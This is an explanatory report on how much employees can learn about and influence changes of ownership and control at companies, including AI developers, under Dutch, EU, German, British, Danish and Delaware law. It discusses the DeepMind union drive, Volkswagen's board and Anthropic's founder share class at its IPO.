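Dutch law requires the company to ask its works council for advice, but the founder owns the shares. If she had sold them without involving the company, its managers could have said that they had made no decision. Dutch judges have sometimes treated an owner's decision as the company's own, but the council would have to persuade the court to do so before it could argue anything else.

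A foreign parent makes this harder still. If the owners of an American developer sell it in California, the managers of its 400-person Dutch subsidiary may learn of the sale from the news. EU law on mass redundancies requires an employer to consult its staff even if the parent company took the decision, but the 2002 directive has no equivalent rule. A Dutch council would have a stronger claim if the parent were selling the Dutch subsidiary separately, or if the worldwide deal came with specific plans for the Dutch office.

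Small offices are mostly exempt from these rules. An American developer with 30 people in Amsterdam does not have to set up a council. If it has no staff representatives, it must let employees advise at a staff meeting on decisions that could lead to job losses or substantial changes in the work of at least a quarter of them. A new owner that planned no such changes would not have to consult them.

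European Works Councils, which represent a multinational's staff across the EU, fill part of the gap. Staff can ask for one only if the company has at least 1,000 employees in the countries covered, including at least 150 in each of two countries. A developer with 900 people in Dublin and 140 in Munich would not qualify. A 2025 EU revision requires management to give a reasoned written reply to the council's opinion before it takes a decision, and to justify any demand for secrecy. It also requires fines large enough to deter violations. Member states have until January 2028 to write these changes into national law. The council still can't veto a decision, and the revision does not automatically suspend a deal when management fails to consult.

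These laws also exist to protect employees, not the wider public. The 2002 directive covers jobs, contracts, work organisation and the state of the business. An employer could answer every question on those subjects without mentioning whether the buyer will keep the safety tests. Dutch law is broader, because a council can advise on the whole decision and give any reasons. But the only consequences the company must describe are those for staff, and judges would probably take a safety objection more seriously if it also concerned employees' work, for instance if the buyer planned to disband the safety team.

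Legislators could widen the scope. The topics that German companies must discuss with an economic committee include environmental protection and, since 2023, human rights and environmental duties in supply chains, both of which concern people outside the company. A requirement to discuss how a takeover would affect AI safety would fit the same list. However, German law exempts companies that mainly pursue scientific aims from the economic committee rules. A business that sells AI software would struggle to claim this exemption, but a nonprofit research laboratory might succeed.

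### What American employers owe

In the United States, a company without a union can usually sell itself without telling its staff beforehand. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closings, but not of a sale in which the new owner keeps all the staff.

Even a union has little claim to be consulted about the sale. The leading case is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. The company, which cleaned and maintained buildings for other businesses, cancelled its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed its 35 employees there. Their recently elected union asked to negotiate, and the company refused. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to bargain over both the decision and its effects.

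The Court ruled for the company. It held that an employer has to bargain over a decision of this kind only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, and the majority found that it does not when an employer closes part of a business for purely economic reasons. The majority thought that management might need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a union could use a duty to bargain to cause delay. The employer must still bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". Justice Brennan dissented because the test considered management's interests but not the workers'.

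A sale of shares or a new share class is even further from the subjects a union can insist on discussing. The majority put financing arrangements among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly, and a founder can sell her stake without dismissing anyone. If an American AI developer had a union, the union could probably demand talks about how a change of owner would affect jobs, but not about the decision to sell.

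American developers can't simply copy a European works council. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate or finance an organisation that deals with them on behalf of staff over pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. A staff panel that was only told about board appointments and mergers would probably be lawful. Its legal position would be weaker if it negotiated over the redundancies that a merger might cause.

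### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Britain wrote the 2002 directive into its Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 and kept them after it left the EU. They apply to companies with at least 50 employees, but only if at least 2% of employees, and no fewer than 15 people, make a request. The employer must then negotiate an arrangement, and if the talks fail, default rules give elected representatives much the same rights as the directive. The Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles disputes between employers and unions, can order a company to comply, and a tribunal can fine it up to £75,000. The regulations expressly prevent the committee from delaying or undoing anything the employer has done or plans to do, including a sale.

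Staff at Google DeepMind in London have instead sought union recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with them. The campaign began after February 2025, when Alphabet dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

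Google refused to voluntarily recognise the unions as bargaining partners on pay, hours and holiday, according to a spokesperson quoted in AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, but it offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, before the unions could turn to the arbitration committee (Reuters, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

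On 12 November 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the committee for confirmation that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind Google DeepMind. The application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had left the earlier talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to staff who did not.

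Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that the vote would come soon, but gave no date. She puts the number of employees at 1,200. The union needs more votes for than against, and organisers hope that over half the staff will take part. If 601 people voted, the lowest turnout that would meet that hope, 301 votes would be enough to win. In an agreement separate from the DeepMind application, Google has let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*; Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

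The organisers want Google to give up its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They also want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, an independent ethics body and, in an email to colleagues that Bot Mutiny quotes, "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". None of these published demands covers information about who controls the company, such as notice of a new chief executive, a change to Alphabet's share classes or a sale of the founders' votes. An ethics body might ask about these matters, but the unions have not said it should. An anonymous DeepMind employee told Steinhorn, second-hand, that some staff at Anthropic were interested in organising because of governance changes that would centralise power.

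Winning the ballot would not by itself give the staff what they want. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers say the union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies employees work on. British law largely supports the lawyers' position. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, a union that wins recognition through the committee has the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A recognised union can also demand information, but only what it needs for that bargaining. Staff would have to use their market power to win any wider concession, and everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought the researchers would be hard to replace.

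The 2004 regulations would give them less power but more information. If the 1,200 employees were their employer's entire workforce, they would need 24 signatures to make a request. If they worked for a larger Google company with, say, 6,000 British staff, they would need 120. Under the default rules, their representatives could then ask about the company's probable development, which could include a change in who runs DeepMind. But they would have no right to be told about a sale of Alphabet's controlling shares in California.

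## Employee seats on the board

Board seats and works councils are the two main forms of codetermination, which gives employees a legal share in company decisions. An employee director is a board member chosen by or from the workforce, with the same duties as the other directors. Employee directors can hear about a merger at the same time as the rest of the board, while a works council hears about it from managers who may have been working on it for weeks. Franca and Doherty, in *Careless whispers*, count 17 EU countries with some form of employee board representation.

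### Who gets a seat

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Staff elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half of it in larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). Even when staff elect half, shareholders can win a tied vote because the chair, who is usually on their side, has a casting vote.

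Under Germany's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), a company with between 2,001 and 10,000 employees normally has a supervisory board of 12. Shareholders choose six members, and the workforce elects four colleagues and two trade-union representatives. If the two sides split six to six over a large acquisition, the chair votes again and the shareholders win seven to six. The employee representatives can block the acquisition only if a shareholder representative joins them.

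The founder in the earlier hypothetical has exactly 2,000 employees, so under German law they would elect a third of her supervisory board. On a board of nine, they would elect three directors, and she could choose the other six with her majority of the votes. All nine would receive the same papers about dismissing a chief executive or buying a rival. But a sale of her own shares would be a contract between her and the buyer, so the board might not hear of it until the buyer asked to inspect the company's books.

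The Act applies only to companies with a German legal form, which excludes Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Aleph Alpha, with around 300 staff, is too small even for the one-third rule. Like the economic committee rules, the Act exempts companies that mainly pursue scientific aims.

Finland has a weaker version, which Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) describe in *Voice at Work*. Since 1991, staff at companies with at least 150 employees have had a right to representation, and they negotiate its form with the company. Most settle on an advisory council. If the talks fail, staff can take 20% of the seats on either a board or the management group, whichever the company chooses. These representatives take no part in choosing or dismissing managers or setting their pay. A Finnish employee director could therefore discuss a merger but not the removal of the chief executive.

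### What an employee director may tell colleagues

An employee director who learns of a merger usually can't tell other staff. Franca and Doherty studied 12 large Slovenian companies, most of them partly state-owned. In each they interviewed a chief executive or other board member, an employee director and a works councillor. Eight companies marked all their board papers confidential, and three marked most of them. Half of the executives and other board members cited past leaks to the press, although shareholder representatives had generally been the source. Four thought it safer to mark everything confidential.

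Almost half of the employee directors did not consult the works council before board meetings. Others passed on confidential information, either with management's unspoken consent or at their own discretion when councillors pressed them. The few who said the confidentiality labels did not hinder them also sat on the works council. These findings come from Slovenia, a small country where managers and staff representatives trust each other little, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, a board seat can clearly inform one employee without informing the rest of the staff.

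Staff can learn more once the board has decided. In July 2025, Volkswagen's supervisory board removed Gunnar Kilian, the executive responsible for personnel. The Volkswagen Works Council (2025) reported the decision to employees in its newspaper and said the employee side's main reason was that Kilian lacked the backing for a new contract. The representatives whom employees had elected to the board had already had a vote on the removal.

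### The merger of RealDanmark and Danske Bank

A Danish case tested how much an employee director may disclose before a deal is public. The staff of RealDanmark, a listed financial group with almost 7,000 employees, had elected Knud Grøngaard to its board. Allan Bang led Finansforbundet, a union with about 50,000 members, including more than 90% of RealDanmark's staff.

On 23 August 2000, after an extraordinary board meeting, Grøngaard told Bang that RealDanmark planned to open merger talks with Danske Bank. Between 28 August and 4 September, Bang told his two deputies and a colleague named Christensen. On 31 August, Christensen bought RealDanmark shares for about €48,000.

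The board discussed the details of the merger on 18 September. Eight days later, Grøngaard went back to Bang for help in preparing staff for the consequences. They talked about the timetable and the rise in RealDanmark's share price, which they understood would be 60% to 70%. Bang then gave the expected date and other details to Christensen and to the head of the union's secretariat. Christensen bought another €214,000 of shares on 29 September. The companies announced the merger on 2 October, and the shares rose by about 65%. Christensen sold within two days at a profit of about €180,000. A court sentenced him to six months in prison.

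Danish prosecutors also charged Grøngaard and Bang, for disclosing inside information rather than trading on it. EU law allowed such disclosure only in the normal course of a person's job or duties, and the Copenhagen court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what that meant. The European court ruled in *Grongaard & Bang* (2005) that a disclosure must be closely linked to the person's duties, strictly necessary for carrying them out, and proportionate. National judges must read this exception narrowly and consider how sensitive the information is. News of a merger between two listed companies is especially sensitive.

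Each disclosure in a chain has to pass the test separately, because each additional person told increases the risk of misuse. Grøngaard could therefore have been right to tell Bang even if Bang had been wrong to tell Christensen. Whether a disclosure passes also depends largely on the duties of an employee director or union leader under national law.

Two Danish courts found against Grøngaard, an employee director who had told his union about a planned merger, and fined him 5,000 kroner, but the Supreme Court cleared him. According to *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), a briefing by the Danish law firm Gorrissen Federspiel, it did so because the merger would affect 20,000 of the union's members and eliminate up to 3,500 jobs, and Grøngaard had wanted to discuss what position to take on it. The judges even considered it justifiable for him to disclose the share exchange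 ratio. The firm concludes that employee directors may consult their union on matters of significant importance to staff if this helps them look after employees' interests, though probably under stricter conditions at listed companies.

Telling all 7,000 employees would probably have failed the European test. Grøngaard needed advice on a position, and he could get that from a union leader. Telling more employees would have increased the risk of insider trading while adding little to the advice. One of the five union officials who heard the secret traded on it, but this is weak evidence of the usual rate, since the case reached the courts only because someone had traded.

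A staff panel is more likely to pass, particularly if its members have a defined duty to advise on mergers and need the information to do so. Consulting safety researchers would be less certain to pass, because the Danish judges relied on the merger's importance to employees. An employee director who asked researchers how a new owner might weaken safety tests would have to show that asking was part of the job.

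The EU's rules on inside information also cover governance decisions. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber), 28 June 2012* (2012) concerned a change of manager at a German company. The court held that a step towards a decision can itself be inside information, as Agence Europe's *Steps preceding a decision may constitute inside information* (2012) reported. For an employee director at a listed company, news of a chief executive's likely departure may therefore be inside information even before the board votes.

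Lewis Silkin's *CJEU confirms insider list notifications can constitute inside information* (2026) describes a ruling that a message saying someone is on an insider list (the register of people with access to a company's secrets) and cannot trade can itself be inside information, even if it doesn't mention the reason. Parker (2024), in *Confidentiality of information and worker participation*, notes that some countries put stock-market rules above employees' collective right to information. These rules matter less at a private company, but directors still owe the company a duty of secrecy.

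### What the studies measured

If employee directors can tell their colleagues so little, their value depends mostly on what they do in the boardroom. Comparing companies with and without them is a poor way to measure this, because the two groups also differ in size, age and industry. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) makes a better comparison using a German reform. Until August 1994, almost all stock corporations had to give staff a third of the supervisory board, however few people they employed. The reform abolished this requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees, but older corporations had to keep the seats.

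The study compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a further check, it used limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect. The employee seats had no measurable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparisons ruled out a gain of more than about 4%. Companies with the seats had, if anything, more capital per worker. This counts against an influential prediction that employees on boards would take so much for themselves that investors would stay away.

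Harju and colleagues compared Finnish companies above and below the 150-employee threshold, before and after the 1991 law. A survey of 300 firms in 1992 suggested that about 81% of those with 150 to 199 employees had adopted some form of representation or were planning to. The researchers found that the law raised output per worker by about 7%. It had no clear effect on how many people left for other jobs, but the rate at which people left for unemployment or other non-work fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Finland was in a severe recession at the time, when protecting jobs may have mattered more than usual.

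The Finnish result partly supports Freeman and Lazear's argument that directors and staff can both gain from sharing information, since the law gave employees little formal power. It fits less well with Hirschman's idea that people who have a voice are less likely to leave. But these studies measured wages, investment, productivity and departures, not whether a company's products were safe for the public. The closest measure was employees' sick leave, which the Finnish law did not affect.

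The studies also provide little evidence about large developers in which staff hold half the seats. Fewer than 10% of the companies in the German sample grew past 500 employees, and their staff held only a third of the seats. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small partly because shareholders can almost always outvote employee directors, and partly because many European employers already consult staff informally. An American company with no custom or law of involving staff in decisions might respond differently.

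### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen's experience suggests that employee directors may not prevent dangerous conduct. From 2007 to 2015 the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Employee representatives held ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board throughout. They also had unusual influence, because the state of Lower Saxony held 20% of the shareholder votes and shared their interest in jobs.

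One explanation is that the employee directors did not know about the software. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* says that people below the executive board decided to install it in late 2006, and that no executive board member knew for many years. Current and former supervisory board members also said they had not known, according to *A scandal rooted in a moribund corporate culture*, a *Financial Times* report reprinted by Gulf News. One former member said that technical matters "were not for us". Both the company and the directors had obvious reasons to deny knowledge.

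European CEO's *The Volkswagen scandal* reports that a technician warned superiors in 2011 that the software might be illegal, with no apparent result. The Truth About Cars' *Osterloh* (2015) reports that Bernd Osterloh, who led the works council, guessed that 10, 50, 100 or more people had been involved. If 100 of the 600,000 employees were involved, or one in 6,000, an elected representative could easily never have met any of them, let alone heard one confess.

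The rival explanation is that the employee representatives had little wish to look. *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), by Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the main parties on the board all wanted growth. Ferdinand Piëch, the chairman until 2015, wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker, and his family and the Porsches controlled 50.7% of the shareholder votes. Lower Saxony wanted jobs for its voters and the employee representatives wanted jobs for their members, so nobody with power had a reason to distrust a plan meant to achieve all of this.

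The *Financial Times* report describes how closely Piëch and the works council worked together. A former director recalled that Piëch would agree a position with the council before taking it to the shareholders' side. Kilian, the executive the board removed in 2025, had earlier moved from the works council to Piëch's personal office and back.

In 2015, months before the fraud became public, Piëch tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The works council and Lower Saxony backed Winterkorn, some of Piëch's relatives did not support the change, and Piëch resigned instead. Employee representatives had helped decide who ran the company, a power that staff at American AI developers lack. They used it to protect a chief executive while the fraud continued under him, although there is no evidence that they knew about the fraud.

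Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that Volkswagen would have behaved better without employee directors. ECGI's *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen?* points out that Wirecard, a German payments company, avoided having employee directors and still committed a huge accounting fraud. It says an informal coalition at Volkswagen was likely, but argues that codetermination was meant to extend democracy to companies and settle conflicts at work, not to monitor managers. Whistleblowers and journalists exposed the fraud at Wirecard, and environmental regulators were key to exposing the misconduct at Volkswagen.

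The second explanation is more worrying for governance and control decisions. Software can stay hidden several levels below the board, but the board has to consider the appointment of a chief executive, so employee directors would at least know about it. They might still approve it for the same reasons as everyone else. At an AI developer, the shared interest could be a faster launch or a higher share price instead of factory jobs.

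### Proposals for AI developers

When Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, the organisers called on Alphabet to appoint an employee representative to its board (The World, 2018). They also wanted the chief diversity officer to make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 2018). Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, replied that employees had "raised constructive ideas" (The Express Tribune), but Alphabet's shareholders still elect its directors.

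Alphabet had 94,000 employees at the time, enough for ten seats on a board of 20 under the German formula, but the organisers wanted one. A single employee director could have asked questions and heard of decisions early, but could not have outvoted the other directors. The founders held a majority of shareholder votes, so they could have decided who filled the seat unless Alphabet's charter reserved it for a staff vote. Two bills in the US Senate went further. Jäger and colleagues note that the Reward Work Act would have let employees elect a third of the directors of larger corporations, and the Accountable Capitalism Act 40%.

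In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) argues for giving AI workers a veto. She expects regulators always to know less about AI than the people building it, and to learn it later. Regulators may block useful work if they act early, and companies may capture them if they wait. She doubts that protecting whistleblowers is enough, because companies can offer departing staff generous payments to stay silent. Since developers constantly revise their goals and methods, she wants employees' ethical judgement to count in every revision.

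She proposes a second chamber alongside the existing board, with investors electing one and workers the other. The two would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. She compares today's companies to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords without a House of Commons.

Under this arrangement, the founder in the hypothetical sale could still sell her shares to the cloud-computing company, which would then control the investors' chamber. But the company could not install a new chief executive unless the workers agreed. If the charter counted the safety team's power to delay releases as a strategic matter, the company would also need the workers' agreement to remove that power. Employees would keep half the control after the sale, so they would not need to discover it in time to stop it.

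Ferreras assumes that employees have the ethical concerns that society wants in AI development, but a workforce that favoured speed could use its veto against a cautious chief executive. The people an unsafe model might harm would elect neither chamber. Her claim that managers' only stated duty is to maximise shareholder value also does not hold for public benefit corporations such as Anthropic.

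Critics of employee directors worry about divided loyalty. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay argues that a board can't supervise the workforce properly when the workforce supplies half its members. ECGI adds that employees, unlike investors with many holdings, depend on one company for their careers and may side with managers who promise to protect their jobs. An employee director at an AI developer might hesitate to support halting a project that employs her colleagues. Other directors have divided loyalties too, as Piëch's ambitions and Lower Saxony's interest in jobs showed at Volkswagen. Danish law addresses this by giving employee directors the same duties as other directors, but the Supreme Court accepted in Grøngaard's case that they may also look after staff.

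One employee seat need not slow a company down, although that is the other common objection to employee directors. RealDanmark had an elected employee on its board and announced its merger less than six weeks after Grøngaard first told Bang about the plan. A second chamber with a veto would probably take longer, and a buyer with other options might not wait.

German companies have found ways to avoid the delay, according to Elson and his co-authors. Shareholder representatives settle much of the business informally or directly with management, the full board meets less often, and members receive their papers shortly before the meeting. An AI developer that did the same could give its staff a third or even half of the seats and still tell them about a merger only when the terms were almost settled.

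## What staff learn as shareholders

Staff at the big American AI developers do not get a vote for directors by being employees, but many own stock, which gives them rights to information that employees otherwise lack. Federal law covers what a company must tell people when it sells them stock. The law of the state where the company is incorporated covers what it must tell them once they own it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are all incorporated in Delaware.

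### Disclosure when a company pays in stock

A company that sells stock in the United States normally has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and publish a prospectus. The SEC's Rule 701 exempts private companies that pay their own staff in stock, but they must give every recipient a copy of the stock plan. If a company issues over $10 million of stock this way in any 12 months, paragraph (e) of the rule also requires it to provide a summary of the plan's terms, an account of the risks, and financial statements no more than 180 days old.

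A private developer with 2,000 employees crosses that threshold when it gives them just over $5,000 of stock each on average, which is very little in this industry. A company that crosses it without making the disclosures loses the exemption for the whole period. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, $160,000 for issuing about $14 million of stock options to staff without showing them its financial statements.

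Staff get these documents when they acquire stock, regardless of what the board is deciding. An employee with an option can buy stock later at a fixed price, and the company must give her the documents a reasonable time before she buys. If she buys in January and the founders propose a new share class for themselves in March, Rule 701 doesn't require the company to tell her. Federal anti-fraud law also forbids a company to hide facts that would matter to a buyer, so a colleague who buys in April would probably read about the proposal among the risks, though neither employee gets a chance to object.

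### Votes, notices and records in Delaware

A company must change its charter to create a new share class. Under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the directors propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. They can vote at a meeting, with at least ten days' notice. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 also lets them approve the change by signing written consents, with no advance notice to anyone else. The company must then promptly notify the voting stockholders who did not sign, but the statute does not require it to explain the change.

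Delaware's judges also require directors to tell stockholders all the material facts when asking them to approve something. This duty covers only the stockholders whose votes the directors seek. If a few large investors have enough votes, the directors can explain the plan to them and send everybody else a short notice afterwards.

Section 251, which governs mergers, is more generous, but only when stockholders vote at a meeting. The company must then notify every stockholder at least 20 days beforehand, including those with non-voting stock, and enclose the merger agreement or a summary of it. If stockholders approve the merger by written consent instead, the company needs no meeting and doesn't have to give the 20 days' notice. If a founder and two investment funds hold 60% of a private developer's votes, staff hold 15%, and no regulator has to clear the deal, the board could approve a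 merger at nine in the morning, the founder and the funds could sign their consents at ten, and the company could complete the merger by noon. Staff would hear of it only afterwards. They may be able to refuse the price and ask a court to value their shares, but this wouldn't undo the merger.

Neither section applies when a founder sells her own shares. In the hypothetical sale to a cloud-computing company, her staff would have no say as stockholders even if they owned every other share.

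Section 220 gives stockholders the right most likely to uncover a board's reasons. A stockholder can inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to her interest as a stockholder. She must make the demand in writing and under oath, and she can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. Judges used to be able to order companies to hand over emails. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court did so for an investor in the software company Palantir, which had changed an agreement on investors' rights and conducted much of its business by email.

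In March 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records to a list of mostly formal documents. It still includes board minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions, and three years of communications to stockholders generally. A stockholder must now describe her purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity", and the company can require her to keep them confidential. To see any other record, she has to show a compelling need and produce clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. The change favours boards that make decisions in conversation, although a court can order the company to produce a substitute if it has kept no minutes.

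A safety researcher would also have trouble meeting the "purpose" requirement. In 1971 Minnesota's Supreme Court, applying Delaware law, denied Charles Pillsbury access to Honeywell's records. He had bought stock in the company to stop it making bombs for the Vietnam War, and the judges thought he cared about the war, not his investment. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed with part of the ruling a year later. The researcher would have a better argument than Pillsbury if her employer were a public benefit corporation, but she would still be wise to say that she suspected the directors of breaching their duties, and to bring some evidence.

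Public benefit corporations must also send their stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their stated purpose and the interests of the people their conduct affects. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this is the closest Delaware law comes to requiring a report on safety. However, the statement covers the past two years and contains little about who will direct the company next.

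### How staff lose these rights

Much of what AI companies call equity is not yet stock. An employee with options isn't a stockholder until she exercises them. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share later, and private companies often delay delivery until they go public or are acquired. For years, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, which gave them a claim on future profits but no votes. An employee may therefore stand to gain or lose several million dollars in a merger without having any right under Delaware law to be told about it.

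Employees who own voting stock may have signed a proxy, which authorises someone else to cast their votes. Under section 212, a proxy is irrevocable if it says so and its holder has a sufficient interest in the stock or the company. Stock agreements at private companies sometimes make the chief executive the proxy holder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote Anthropic shares owned by charities.

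Staff can also sign away some of their rights to information. Under Section 229 of Delaware's corporation law, a signed waiver counts as notice, whether the stockholder signs it before or after the event. It is less certain whether an employee can waive her right to inspect records. A former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul had waived that right when he acquired his stock, and later tried to inspect records under California law. A Delaware judge ruled in 2020 that only Delaware law applied, but did not decide whether the waiver was valid. Federal law voids any agreement to give up the Rule 701 disclosures.

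| | Options or undelivered units | Non-voting stock | Voting stock with a proxy | Voting stock with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 701(e) documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of written consents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Notice of a merger meeting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on a merger | No | No | The proxy holder votes | Yes, unless promised in advance |
| Inspection of records | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |

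### Anthropic's change of control

Anthropic's founders had no special voting stock before its listing. According to loops, who worked from the company's charter, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and holders of voting preferred stock elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose the other four, though one of those seats was empty.

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft Form S-1, the document a company must file before it sells stock to the public. In the two-paragraph announcement, the company said that it might go public and that it had not set a price or a number of shares. It did not mention who would control the votes.

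That news came from reporters in mid-August, when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with a plan to give the founders stock with extra votes. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, says that Bloomberg also reported the plan and that Anthropic did not respond to either outlet. Dario Amodei and the other six founders each owned only about 2% of the company.

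By 24 September, Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters summary of that report, said the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes and employees would receive a special stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

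The rules of the trust were still secret. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large a majority that required. Early in October, loops called on the company to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement at once, and guessed that the listing might soon force it to do so. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, noted that Anthropic had been courting stock-market investors without disclosing the trust's provisions.

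Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, with 33 exhibits. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among them, so the trust agreement is now public. The exhibits also include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, which loops had described as private. Rijo lists none of them as a voting agreement. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its supplier contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

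Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed the 50.1% figure and called the founders' special share Class F. The founders' economic stake is far smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or 1.68 billion for all seven. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. This implies that the founders together own around 10%, about the same as the hypothetical founder's stake.

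Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

### What Anthropic's staff knew and could do

There appears to be no public account of what Anthropic told its employees about the founders' share before the press reported it, or of whether the company asked their opinion. Staff may have known a good deal. The Information's sources could have been employees, but they could equally have been investors or advisers.

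It is also unclear whether employees who owned stock could vote on the plan. Business Standard says that Anthropic asked shareholders, but not which ones. Holders of common stock elected two directors, so an employee who had turned her options into common stock may well have had a vote on the plan too. She would have lost it if her stock agreement contained a proxy, and colleagues with only unused options or undelivered units would have had no vote. If Anthropic collected written consents, it could also have stopped asking once it had enough signatures. No public source seems to say how it held the vote, or how staff voted if they did.

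The filing gave employees a vote through Class E stock, which goes to all staff except the founders, carries no economic rights, and can be voted "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. Employees could not have used Class E stock to vote against the founders' share, because Anthropic planned to issue that share just before the offering closed and to authorise Class E only afterwards.

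Class E could still matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, founders who want to overrule the trustees need their staff's agreement, which gives staff a say over control that few other American employees have. But it would also mean that the founders and staff can together defeat a trust that is supposed to check the company. Much depends on how far employees vote independently of the founders.

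Staff who can vote as shareholders would probably also receive information about what they are voting on. Under Delaware law, Anthropic would have to notify Class E holders of a meeting at which they could vote, and directors seeking their votes would have to disclose the material facts to them. They would get nothing extra about matters outside the limited list on which their class can vote. Rijo notes that an employee who joins a competitor also loses the stock. In Hirschman's terms, she loses her voice when she exits, and this most affects the researchers who can most credibly threaten to leave for a rival.

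### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes Anthropic's filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company wants to be able to put that mission ahead of pressure from investors. Without the Class F share, the seven founders, who hold a tenth of the stock, could easily lose a vote to funds that wanted a faster release. The founders have also pledged to give away most of their stock, and they can do so without handing control to someone else because the share's votes don't depend on their holdings.

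The trust is meant to restrain the founders in turn. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and said that its trustees own no Anthropic stock and are independent of managers and investors. Under the filing's plan for the founders' departure, once their share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace the directors. KSL connects this arrangement with the company's fear of AI falling into authoritarian hands.

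Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that it leaves judgements about AI safety to a small group for years. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. He thinks the trust, which would take over once enough of them had left, looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The trust's members include a former central banker, a physicist and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. KSL adds that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on its nominating committee.

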